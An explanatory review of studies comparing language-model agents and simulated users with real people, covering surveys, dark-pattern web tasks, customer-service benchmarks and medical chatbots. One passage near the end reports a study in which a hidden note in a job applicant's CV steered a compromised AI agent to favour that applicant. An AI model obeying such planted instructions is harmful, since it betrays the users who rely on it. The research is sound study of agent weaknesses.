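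Evidence against replacing participants with models comes from attempts to reproduce people's opinions rather than the effects of experiments. Some of these attempts use digital twins, which are models given a detailed profile of a real person and asked to answer as that person would. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), another part of the Pew study, found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. In a separate study, reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), digital twins did not reproduce the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

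These findings are compatible with GPT-4's success, because an experiment measures a difference between groups. If a model overstates support for a policy by 20 points both among people who read a message and among those who did not, the errors cancel out and its estimate of the message's effect is correct. In an opinion poll, the same error would leave the estimate of support 20 points too high. This may also be why the *Nature* study found somewhat better accuracy for Republican samples, while Pew found Republicans' opinions especially hard to estimate.

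Further training can restore some of the missing variation. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on simulated groups whose averages and spread matched the published results of 63 human studies, along with data on individuals. On the 15 other studies, the resulting model, Chiron, had an average error in *d* of 0.22. Where people had shown no significant effect, Chiron also showed none in 14 cases, compared with 2 to 5 for the general-purpose models. But it detected only 20 of the effects that people did show, while the others detected 29 to 31. Predicting individuals remained difficult, with Chiron correctly predicting about 50% of a person's withheld answers across 29 kinds of question and the three leading models predicting 39% to 42%.

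A safer approach is to combine a model's predictions with answers from real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated participants unreliable and mainly studies this alternative. Suppose a model's predictions for 10,000 people average 5.2, and researchers survey a random 200 of those people. The predictions for those 200 average 5.1, but their real answers average 4.4. The predictions are about 0.7 too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 4.5. Because the correction comes from a random sample, the estimate is right on average even if the model predicts poorly.

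The better the model predicts individuals' answers, the fewer people the researchers need to survey. If its predictions correlate with those answers at 0.8, and the researchers weight them optimally, the survey of 200 people is about as precise as an ordinary survey of 556. At a correlation of 0.4, it is only as precise as an ordinary survey of 238. The added precision depends on predicting how people differ from one another, which is what current models do worst.

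## Do agents and people fall for deceptive web pages for the same reasons?

Deceptive web pages let researchers compare how agents and people act, not just how they answer survey questions. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interface features that lead users into choices they did not intend. Guo and colleagues, who found nearly equal overall rates for people and the best agent, wrote 123 examples of nine common patterns. A browser extension inserted them into 55 live websites as the pages loaded. Each of the 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza or putting a jacket in the shopping bag, led through an altered page.

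The 29 participants, aged 18 to 37, each did 10 to 20 tasks in a private room on a university campus without knowing what the study was about. Afterwards, 25 of them said they had thought the patterns belonged to the websites.

Three of the five agents used Browser Use, software that gives a model both a screenshot and a list of elements from the page's code. These three ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other two saw only screenshots: Anthropic's agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's, which ran a model based on GPT-4o. The agents' overall avoidance rates ranged from 62.4% to 68.3%, compared with 67.5% for people.

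### Similar totals, similar order

The table gives the percentage of each pattern that people and three of the agents avoided.

| Dark pattern | How a user fails | People | GPT-5, code and screenshots | Claude, code and screenshots | Claude, screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | Clicks a paid option that the page makes more prominent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forced action | Downloads an app that only seems to be required | 92 | 91 | 92 | 83 |
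| Fake social proof | Accepts an offer that others have supposedly taken | 91 | 93 | 94 | 93 |
| Pop-up advertisement | Clicks the advertisement instead of closing it | 86 | 100 | 93 | 66 |
| Confirm-shaming | Accepts an offer when the "no" button is worded to cause guilt | 85 | 94 | 88 | 97 |
| Disguised advertisement | Clicks an advertisement that looks like a normal button | 60 | 69 | 47 | 84 |
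| Trick wording | Picks the wrong button because of a double negative | 47 | 43 | 52 | 34 |
| Preselection | Leaves a paid extra selected | 44 | 37 | 33 | 19 |
| Hidden information | Never opens the text that hides a fee | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Guo and colleagues found no detectable overall effect of who did the task (p = 0.18), but the data do not show equivalence within 5 percentage points. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 90% interval of about −5.5 to +7 points for the difference between people and the GPT-5 agent.

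The interaction between group and deceptive pattern was significant (p < 0.001), meaning that the differences among the six groups (people and the agents) depended on the pattern. Yet none of the 135 comparisons between two groups on a single pattern was significant. These results are compatible because each comparison rests on only about 30 attempts per group, and correcting for 135 comparisons means that even the largest difference needs a p-value below about 0.0004. For example, people avoided 44% of preselected options and the Gemini agent only 13%, which would give a p-value of about 0.007 if this were the only comparison. The interaction test also covers all six groups at once, so its result may reflect differences among the agents more than differences between agents and people.

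The nine patterns had much the same order of difficulty for people and agents, with correlations between people's avoidance rates and each agent's ranging from 0.90 to 0.98. The way the tasks are scored could produce most of this correlation without a shared cause. A user fails on preselection and hidden information by doing nothing, and fails on the other seven patterns by clicking something.

A simple program with no habits, language or understanding of shops could match people about as well as the agents did. It would never open or change anything the task does not mention, would turn down every extra offer, and would guess when it met two similar buttons or a confusing sentence. This program would fail every task with preselection or hidden information, avoid half of the disguised advertisements and trick wordings, and avoid every other deceptive design. Its overall avoidance rate would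 be about 65%, and its results would correlate with people's at about 0.95.

Agreement on individual pages would be stronger evidence. The published percentages imply that people avoided the deceptive pattern in 204 of 302 attempts, with about one attempt per task. One attempt per task is too few to show how much people agree with one another on a given page, so there is no human-to-human ceiling to compare the agents with. Guo and colleagues also do not report error consistency between agents and people.

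People differed most clearly from the simple program on preselected options and hidden fees, the two patterns it would always fail. They avoided about 31% of these, while the five agents together avoided about 17%, and every agent did worse than people on both patterns. This comparison is only suggestive because the two patterns were chosen after the results were known. The difference may arise because people check things they weren't asked to check more often than agents do.

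### How the input format causes errors

Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both input formats. With page code and screenshots, it avoided 93% of the pop-ups but only 47% of the disguised advertisements. With screenshots alone, it avoided 66% of the pop-ups and 84% of the disguised advertisements. Its overall avoidance rates were similar, at 66.0% and 62.4%, even though the mix of deceptions it fell for was different.

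Guo and colleagues examined recordings of the agents to find out why. Many of the pop-ups that caught agents had a close button that was hard to see. On the UPS website, for example, the button was faint and sat in the top right corner. An agent with only a screenshot has to find the button in the image. Browser Use finds it in the page's code, draws a box around it on the screenshot and includes it in the list of things the model can click.

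The same boxes can hide the warning on a disguised advertisement. On the Starbucks website, a fake button with "Advertisement" in small print above it appeared next to the real checkout button. Browser Use drew its box around the fake button but left out the small print, so the model received what looked like an ordinary button. An agent working from the whole screenshot could more easily connect the label with the button.

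People see the page much as the screenshot-only agents do, but they avoided 86% of the pop-ups and 60% of the disguised advertisements, which was closer to the results of the agents that read the code. Software that separated a button from its label cannot have caused people to click on the disguised advertisements.

The two versions of Claude also ran on different software with different instructions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the format. The model matters too, since GPT-5 avoided 69% of the disguised advertisements and Claude avoided 47% on the same software. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026) found that dark patterns steered the open model GLM-4.5V in 45% of tasks when it received only the accessibility tree and in 65% when it received screenshots with numbered marks. However, it also failed to finish more tasks with the accessibility tree (27%, compared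 with 12%), and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the dark pattern.

A more direct test is to change a page's code while leaving its appearance almost the same. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with a pop-up that offered a premium subscription. Susceptibility fell by 42% for Browser Use and by 63% for another agent, DoBrowser, compared with the original pop-up. Three other agents never fell for either version. People would hardly notice the change, so it should barely affect how often they subscribe. The agents also completed far fewer tasks, probably because they no longer understood what the buttons did, so they had not become more careful. The experiment covered one pop-up, with three runs of each version.

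The same study found an error that a person could not make. Browser Use was asked to retrieve the first sentence of a news article, working from the page's code without screenshots. Several pop-up windows covered the page, but Browser Use could still operate the elements behind them, and it clicked a "donate now" button that the windows would have blocked for a human reader.

Giving agents vision does not reliably make them less susceptible to deceptive pages. Ersoy and colleagues tested three agents with and without vision. With vision, two were more susceptible and one was less so, and all three completed fewer tasks.

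### Habit in people, task pursuit in agents?

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied why the failures happened. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested six agents. Four used Browser Use, each with a different model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the other two were Anthropic's computer-use agent and OpenAI's Operator. The 22 human participants each did eight of the tasks alone, so about 11 people attempted each task.

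People and agents struggled with similar patterns. Only 33% of people unticked a consent box for personalised advertising, and 20% avoided a clause about data sharing buried in the terms. All four agents on Browser Use left the box ticked. Anthropic's agent and Operator paused to ask the user, as their developers had trained or instructed them to do in sensitive situations. Both people and agents did well against countdown timers and guilt-inducing buttons.

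Tang and colleagues conclude that the failures agents and people shared had different causes. In interviews after each task, people described acting out of habit. Several said they scanned a page for anything that "jumps out", which would explain why they missed the buried clause. Others said they accepted a demand to register because websites often make one. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues described similar habits, such as closing pop-ups by reflex without reading them.

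The agents' written reasoning suggests that they fell for the deceptive designs because they were focused on completing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the ticked consent box and left it ticked. One wrote that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one." Another site slipped an extra product into the cart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate but went on to the checkout, whereas 70% of people removed it.

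Tang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that agents lack this kind of correction. The four agents on Browser Use paid for the extra product, while Anthropic's agent and Operator avoided it. These two commercial agents had the same outcome as people, so the difference between people and the other four cannot come from a limitation that all agents share.

Task pursuit also explains only some of the failures. When the researchers sorted the reasons for agents' failures, "unaware of dark patterns" came up 16 times, and noticing a pattern but judging it irrelevant came up five times. People, too, reported not having noticed a pattern in 59% of their responses after working alone. If both usually fail because they overlook something, the contrast between habit and task pursuit may describe the same behaviour in different words, since a shopper who looks only for what "jumps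 out" and an agent that considers only what the task requires are both ignoring the rest of the page.

The evidence about why people and agents made their choices is weak for both groups, because people's explanations and models' written reasoning can be wrong about what caused a choice. People explained their choices afterwards, using a recording of their session as a reminder. Operator did not show its reasoning while it worked, so the researchers asked for its reasons afterwards. Tang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

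Some tasks also tested whether users followed instructions more than whether they were deceived. On three of the sites, the user could avoid the pattern only by abandoning the task. One of these sites had instructions to subscribe to a creator, and a notice above the button that subscribing meant sharing personal data. An agent that understood the notice and subscribed as instructed would still count as a failure, and so would a person who did not mind sharing the data. On other tasks, users could easily succeed by accident. One site described a product in emotional language, and a user who bought any other product avoided the pattern. GPT-4o did so, explaining that it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price".

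An experiment by Cuvin and colleagues gives better evidence that lack of awareness is only part of the cause, because it does not depend on what the agents report. The researchers told agents which type of trick was on the page and how to avoid it. With this warning, the share of tasks in which GPT-5 fell for the trick dropped from 71% to 39%, and GPT-4o's share dropped from 79% to 48%. People did not receive the same warning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would respond similarly.

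### Why did agents do much worse in another study?

Across *DECEPTICON* as a whole, dark patterns steered agents and people at very different rates. It has 700 tasks, 600 on websites generated by language models and 100 on archived copies of real sites. Cuvin and colleagues tested six main agents and recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online service for research participants. Dark patterns steered people in 31% of the tasks on generated sites and 33% of those on real ones.

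In their summary, the researchers give the figure for agents as over 70%. Four of the six agents exceeded that on the generated sites, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 68% and OpenAI's o3 60%. On the real sites, the range was 55% to 71%. All the agents were still much more susceptible than people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, the agents completed about 99% or more of the tasks, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

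Both studies tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The next table gives the percentage of tasks on generated sites in which each type of pattern succeeded, so higher numbers are worse here.

| Type of pattern | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as adding or preselecting extras | 55 | 63 | 86 |
| Urgency, such as a countdown or a claim of low stock | 23 | 77 | 50 |
| Misdirection, such as trick questions | 23 | 51 | 47 |
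| Social proof, such as claims of popularity | 18 | 89 | 94 |
| Obstruction, such as making it hard to cancel | 44 | 96 | 92 |
| Forced action, such as needless registration | 34 | 65 | 46 |

The two studies found similar results for extras that the user has to notice and remove. In *SusBench*, people missed 56% of preselected options and the GPT-5 agent missed 63%. The corresponding figures for sneaking in *DECEPTICON* were 55% and 63%. The results differ most for social proof. GPT-5 fell for 7% of these designs in *SusBench* and 89% in *DECEPTICON*, while people fell for 9% and 18%.

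The tasks probably account for much of this. In *SusBench*, a claim of popularity typically promoted something the user had not asked for, such as a protection plan, so an agent could ignore the claim and decline the offer. In *DECEPTICON*, a trick could affect the choice the user had asked the agent to make. In one task, the agent had to buy the "best" air fryer, and a pop-up urged the user to secure a particular model before it disappeared. With nothing else to define "best", an agent may treat the seller's claims as information, whereas a person has seen enough advertising to discount them.

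This explanation needs a direct test. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one product carried a claim that more than 300 people had bought it in the past month, and all six agents chose a different product. But this result comes from a single page, and an agent that took the first suitable product would also have avoided the promoted one if it was listed later.

The mix of deceptive patterns explains less. Obstruction worked on GPT-5 almost every time in *DECEPTICON*, and *SusBench* had no separate category for it. But leaving out the obstruction tasks would lower GPT-5's overall rate only from 71% to 67%, and people's from 31% to 29%.

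The way Cuvin and colleagues made their tasks might also have favoured people, since keeping tasks because agents failed them would have raised the agents' failure rate. A language model designed the patterns, an agent tried each task, and human checkers then reduced 1,990 candidates to 600. However, the stated criteria for keeping a task were that the pattern worked, the task was possible and the example was not redundant. The researchers also ran only one round of generation, to avoid fitting the patterns to the agent's weaknesses. The gap on the archived real sites is further evidence against selection as the main explanation, since a language model did not design those patterns.

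Software is another possible cause. GPT-5 ran on Browser Use in *SusBench* and on a simpler system in *DECEPTICON*. The simpler system's prompt included an instruction not to interact with "useless web elements", with login buttons and donations as examples. That could discourage an agent from removing a donation that a shop had added to its cart. The best result came from o3 on Browser Use, but that agent differed from the others in both model and software. Even o3 fell for the deception in 60% of the social proof tasks, more than three times the human rate.

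The human samples differed as well. One was made up of young, frequent online shoppers tested in a room on campus, and the other of people who take part in online studies for pay. But their overall failure rates were almost the same, at 32.5% for the campus sample and between 31% and 33% for the online one, while the agents' rates roughly doubled from one set of tasks to the other. If agents and people generally fell for dark patterns for the same reasons, tasks that made agents fail twice as often should have made people fail more often too. Running the same agents, on the same software, through both sets of tasks would show how much of the change in the agents' rates comes from the tasks.

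### Why larger models fell for more tricks

Cuvin and colleagues also found that more capable models were more susceptible. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the susceptibility rate rose from 44% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 74% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason for up to 16,384 tokens instead of 256 raised its rate from 39% to 71%. More reasoning effort made little difference for o3, whose rate stayed between 67% and 70%.

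Part of the increase comes from weak models failing before a trick can work. The smallest Qwen model completed 12% of the tasks, and in at least 44% of its runs it neither completed the task nor fell for the trick. The largest completed 39%, and its rates of completing the task and falling for the trick add up to more than 100%, because an agent can complete a task and still buy an unwanted extra. Similarly, at least 45% of Gemini's runs ended in neither outcome with 256 tokens, compared with at least about 2% with 16,384 tokens.

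Ersoy and colleagues saw the same effect in other agents. When a page contained a single dark pattern, their six agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Agent-E, a weak performer, fell for it only 12% of the time, but in two-thirds of its runs it avoided the trick and failed the task. The researchers watched 50 recordings of runs with this outcome from the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent had stalled or stopped before the trick could take effect, and only in a minority had it deliberately avoided the trick. Low susceptibility can therefore come from incompetence, which is another way an agent can match the human rate without sharing human caution.

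Longer reasoning may also do some harm directly. In the air fryer task, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 256 reasoning tokens dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought another product. With 16,384, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product, and bought the promoted one. This is a single example, and the interpretation relies on the model's written reasoning.

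All the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the rates are not good estimates for the agents of late 2026. The trend is also a poor guide to what happens once nearly every model can finish the task, because it partly reflects which models could finish it at all.

### Do agents' failures matter less if people fail as often?

Ersoy and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether a person would have done better than the agents. Equal error rates would offer some reassurance to someone deciding whether to shop in person or send an agent. If both would buy the same unwanted extras equally often, using the agent would cost no more on average.

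But an agent and people with similar overall avoidance rates can still lose different amounts of money on a particular site. The Gemini agent in *SusBench* had an overall avoidance rate of 63.8%, less than 4 points below people's, but it left 87% of preselected options in place, while people left 56%. At those rates, a preselected $10 protection plan would cost the agent's users an average of $8.70 per purchase, compared with $5.60 for people shopping for themselves.

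Delegating a task also changes who can catch a mistake. A shopper who sees an extra product in the cart can remove it, as most participants in the study by Tang and colleagues did, but someone who has sent an agent may not see the cart. In a second condition, participants watched a recording of Operator and could stop it. They avoided more dark patterns than when they worked alone, including 80% of the preselected consent boxes instead of 33%. Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which had paused at that box when tested alone. But participants reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66% of their responses, compared with 59% when they did the tasks themselves, and several had looked only at the product the agent chose.

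Agents' errors can also be more alike than people's. If a page fools 32% of shoppers, about 320 out of 1,000 will pay for the extra. If 1,000 people use the same agent, its copies will tend to respond to that page similarly, so the number who pay may be far above or below 320. An agent's responses do vary between runs, but a seller can test different versions of a page on the agent, then show it the one that works most often whenever a customer sends it.

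## How well do simulated users predict real users?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a customer, patient or survey participant, unlike the agents in the dark pattern studies, which shopped on someone's behalf. Developers use simulated users to test a product or another AI system before real people use it. If the simulated users don't make the mistakes that people make, the tests can miss faults in the product. For example, a customer-service agent that handles forgetful customers badly could pass every test if the simulated customers always remember their order numbers.

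### How a simulated user is built

The model usually receives a persona, a goal and instructions on how to behave. The persona can be as short as a person's sex, age, education and income. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used nine attributes, including personality, hobbies and spending habits. The goal covers what the user wants, such as a refund for an air purifier, and which facts the user knows. The instructions may tell the model to hold back information until asked for it.

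In a survey or a one-off decision, the model then picks an answer. In a conversation, software passes messages between the simulated user and the system under test until the simulated user ends the exchange.

Researchers use simulated users to forecast how people will respond to requests for their data, and developers use them to test and train customer-service agents. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) explains that medical schools use simulated patients because the actors who traditionally play patients are expensive to recruit and train. Some security researchers have proposed simulated users as "crash dummies" that would face attacks and manipulation in place of people.

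### Forecasting security and privacy choices

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked such forecasts against 15 published studies of people. Their benchmark, SP-ABCBench, turns these studies into 30 tests. Four compare simulated and human answers to questionnaires about security or privacy. Eleven recreate experiments in which changing one detail of a situation changed what people did. The other 15 check relationships between answers, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing data.

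Twelve models from 2025 simulated the participants. Their average scores ranged from 50 out of 100 for GPT-4.1 to 64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Larger or newer models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61, 11 points more than the larger GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 scored 59 with more reasoning and 60 with less.

The order of the models depended on the personas, so these results don't show that larger models simulate users less well. The scores above come from personas that listed only demographic facts. When the personas also described how the person tends to behave in the situation being tested, GPT-4.1's score rose to about 58 and GPT-4.1 Mini's fell to 54.

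The meaning of a score depends on the type of test. Li and colleagues score questionnaires as 100 × (1 − |*d*|/2), where *d* is Cohen's *d* between the simulated and human answers. The average questionnaire score of 66 therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large enough to mislead anyone measuring how worried the public is.

For the experiments, the score depends on *r*, the rate of a behaviour in one condition divided by its rate in the other. The conditions are ordered so that *r* is above 1 when the effect goes in the same direction as in humans. The score is 50*r* if *r* is 1 or less, and 50 + 50 × ln(*r*)/ln(100) if it is more, up to a maximum of 100. One experiment found that people reveal more about themselves on a casual-looking web page than on a formal one. The table shows how some invented results would score.

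| Reveal information on the casual page | Reveal information on the formal page | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 40 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 54 |
| 63% | 1% | 63 | 95 |

Li and colleagues describe 100 as perfect alignment with people, but this formula leaves out the size of the human effect, so it does not measure how closely a simulation matches them. If 70% of real people revealed information on the casual page and 50% on the formal one, a perfect simulation would score 54, while one that greatly exaggerated the effect could score 95. A simulated user that ignored the page's design would score 50. The median score on these tests was 51.5, a ratio of only about 1.15, so in a typical test the change that had affected people made little difference to the simulated users.

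Some combinations of model, persona and prompt scored above 95. GPT-5 was the clearest success when prompted to weigh everyday benefits, effort and risks as an ordinary person would. It scored 96.7 on a test of how privacy concern, trust, perceived risk and willingness to share data are related. That test's score does measure closeness to people, and 96.7 means the simulated relationships differed from the published ones by less than 0.02 on average.

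Li and colleagues also report scores above 95 on some experiments, where a high score can be a sign of exaggeration. In one test, simulated users saw a website's sign-up page with or without a link to a privacy policy. With one type of persona, 79 of 100 simulated users gave real information when the link was there, and none did when it was missing. This result gets the maximum score, but it is hard to believe that every real visitor would enter false details if the link were missing.

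The best combinations of model and persona are also hard to use for forecasting. Twelve models and four types of persona make 48 combinations for each test, and some will match a known human result partly by luck. A company forecasting the response to a new product has no human result to compare them against, so it can't tell which combination to use.

### The control paradox

In 2013 Laura Brandimarte and colleagues found that people answered more of the sensitive questions they were asked when they had explicit control over which answers would be published. This is called the control paradox, because a feature meant to protect people's privacy can lead them to reveal more. For SP-ABCBench, simulated users had to decide whether to answer a question about shameful fantasies. Half of them learned that they could later review their answers and choose which to include in a report.

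Li and colleagues report that control made simulated users disclose less in some simulations, whereas it made real users disclose more. A company relying on such a simulation would expect new privacy settings to make its users disclose less, when the settings might make them disclose more.

However, the scoring appears backwards in the published description. The score is disclosure with little control divided by disclosure with more control, and a ratio above 1 counts as a match with people. But people disclosed more when they had more control, so a match should be a ratio below 1. If the researchers scored the test as described, the simulations they counted as reversals were the ones that behaved like people. The example shows how a forecast could go wrong, but it is weak evidence that these models get the control paradox wrong.

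### Simulated customers

The benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange a suitcase or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and makes changes. A program then checks whether the shop's or airline's database is in the correct state.

The agent's score depends partly on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

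Seshadri and colleagues then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. The tasks were spread evenly across six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants, its success rate was 45.2%.

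This difference is only about 5 points because much larger differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. The average gap across the six levels of success with simulated customers was 15.1 points.

Some of this gap would appear even if people and simulated customers behaved identically. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that completes a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five. Repeating the simulation would therefore also produce some successes on the "impossible" tasks. A fairer comparison would use one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with people.

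The simulation also fit some groups better than others. Among white Americans who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and the average gap was 11.7 points. Among Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and the average gap was 20.3 points. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants over 55, the difference in success grew to 19 points, although only 22 people in the second group were that old. The gap for young Indian participants was 18.9 points, the same as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not learn that it served some real customers much worse than others.

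Seshadri and colleagues also examined why conversations failed, using 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and the customer alone for 40%. With real customers, they blamed the agent alone for 24% and the customer alone for 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests, but real customers more often needed help making their requests clear.

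*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

Zhou and colleagues also combined six measures into an index of how closely simulated customers resemble people. The measures cover how customers write, share information, ask questions and react to problems, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 compared with one another, which gives a human ceiling much like the one for error consistency.

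Real customers may differ from simulated ones even more than this study's participants did. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played their part badly, which probably removed some confused or careless behaviour. The participants were also following a script, so they had less at stake than customers who want their own money back.

Simulated customers also rated the agent more generously than people did. After each conversation, people and models filled in the same survey. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task. Its ratings could therefore make an agent look more pleasant and slightly less competent than people found it.

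The benchmark's automated check is not a reliable substitute for people's judgement either. Participants considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. This can happen, for example, when an agent satisfies the customer but leaves the database in a different state from the one the check requires.

Even with more recent simulators, an agent's score still depends on which one is used. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven simulated users, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 375 tasks from newer versions of the benchmark. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulated user. In about a quarter of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the success rate,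 but it reduced the number of steps the agent took.

Jain and Sandhu measure whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they behave like people. A simulated customer that never misread its instructions would get a perfect score, even though human customers were at fault in most of the failed conversations that Seshadri and colleagues examined.

### Simulated patients

People who use a medical chatbot can reach the wrong answer even when the chatbot is able to give the right one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study that gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o,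 Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. They ran ten conversations for each combination of the ten situations and three chatbots, 300 in all.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
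| Simulated patients using the chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbot | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The simulation correctly showed that a chatbot names conditions less accurately through a conversation than from the full description, but it underestimated the drop and showed no drop in choosing what to do.

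Information was lost at two points in the human conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and in nine of those the person never added any more symptoms. Across all conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, but many people left it out of their answer. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, only a third of which were correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

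A simulated patient probably avoids much of this because the model playing it has medical knowledge. A person who doesn't know which symptoms matter may not mention them, and may not recognise the correct suggestion among several wrong ones. The model can mention the relevant symptoms and recognise the correct suggestion, even if its persona has never studied medicine.

The simulation also predicted poorly which situations people would find difficult. When simulated patients were one percentage point more accurate in choosing an action, people were only 0.2 to 0.33 points more accurate, depending on the chatbot. Perfect prediction would have produced a one-point increase. Accuracy in naming conditions showed no clear relationship between the two groups. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on only ten situations. All three chatbots also date from 2024, and better ones might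 ask more useful questions, but a simulated patient that gives the relevant details unprompted could not show how much those questions help.

### Simulating people who are being deceived

Tests of manipulation need simulated users that miss what real people miss. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a human result that such a simulation would have to reproduce. In the study, 303 people did everyday or professional tasks with an AI agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV led the agent to favour that applicant. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed an attack, although 75% had felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI.

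A simulated user that never noticed anything would come within 9 percentage points of that rate, but it would be useless for testing a defence because it would miss every warning.

A better test is whether the same warnings work on simulated and real users. In this study, security warnings often made real users trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. A simulated user that became suspicious whenever it read a warning would make the weaker warnings look effective.

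### How simulated users go wrong

Simulated users can be more careful, cooperative or uniform than real users, or they can react to a change in the opposite way. Each of these failures misleads developers differently.

Simulated users are excessively cautious mainly when their personas mention privacy or security. In the sign-up test, nearly all the simulated users whose personas described their general attitudes to privacy entered false details, whether or not the page linked to a privacy policy. In a questionnaire about shredding personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated users whose personas described their protective habits chose the highest answer. With more general personas, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. People often care about security without acting on it, so a simulation in which users act on every concern will underestimate how many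 people a risky design would harm.

Simulated customers make the agent's job too easy. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode, ran into a login problem and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three messages. When something went wrong, simulated customers were more likely than real ones to suggest another approach and less likely to complain.

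Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when 146 people and simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with a chatbot. People usually worked through a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. A chatbot can do well with these simulated users even if it is bad at tracking a plan that changes during the conversation.

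Simulated users can be too guarded in one setting and too helpful in another, so developers would need to know which way the simulation errs for the product they are testing before they could correct the results.

Simulated users also vary too little, as simulated survey participants do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and medical situation in Bean and colleagues' study, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Suppose 5% of real patients with certain symptoms would stay at home when they should call an ambulance. A simulated patient that always makes the most common choice would never make this mistake, however many times the researchers ran the test.

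Some researchers have counted consistency as a strength of simulated users. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reports that its simulated patient gave more stable results than people who played patients. This stability helps when comparing two medical chatbots under the same conditions, but it makes the simulation less useful for testing how either one handles the variety of real patients.

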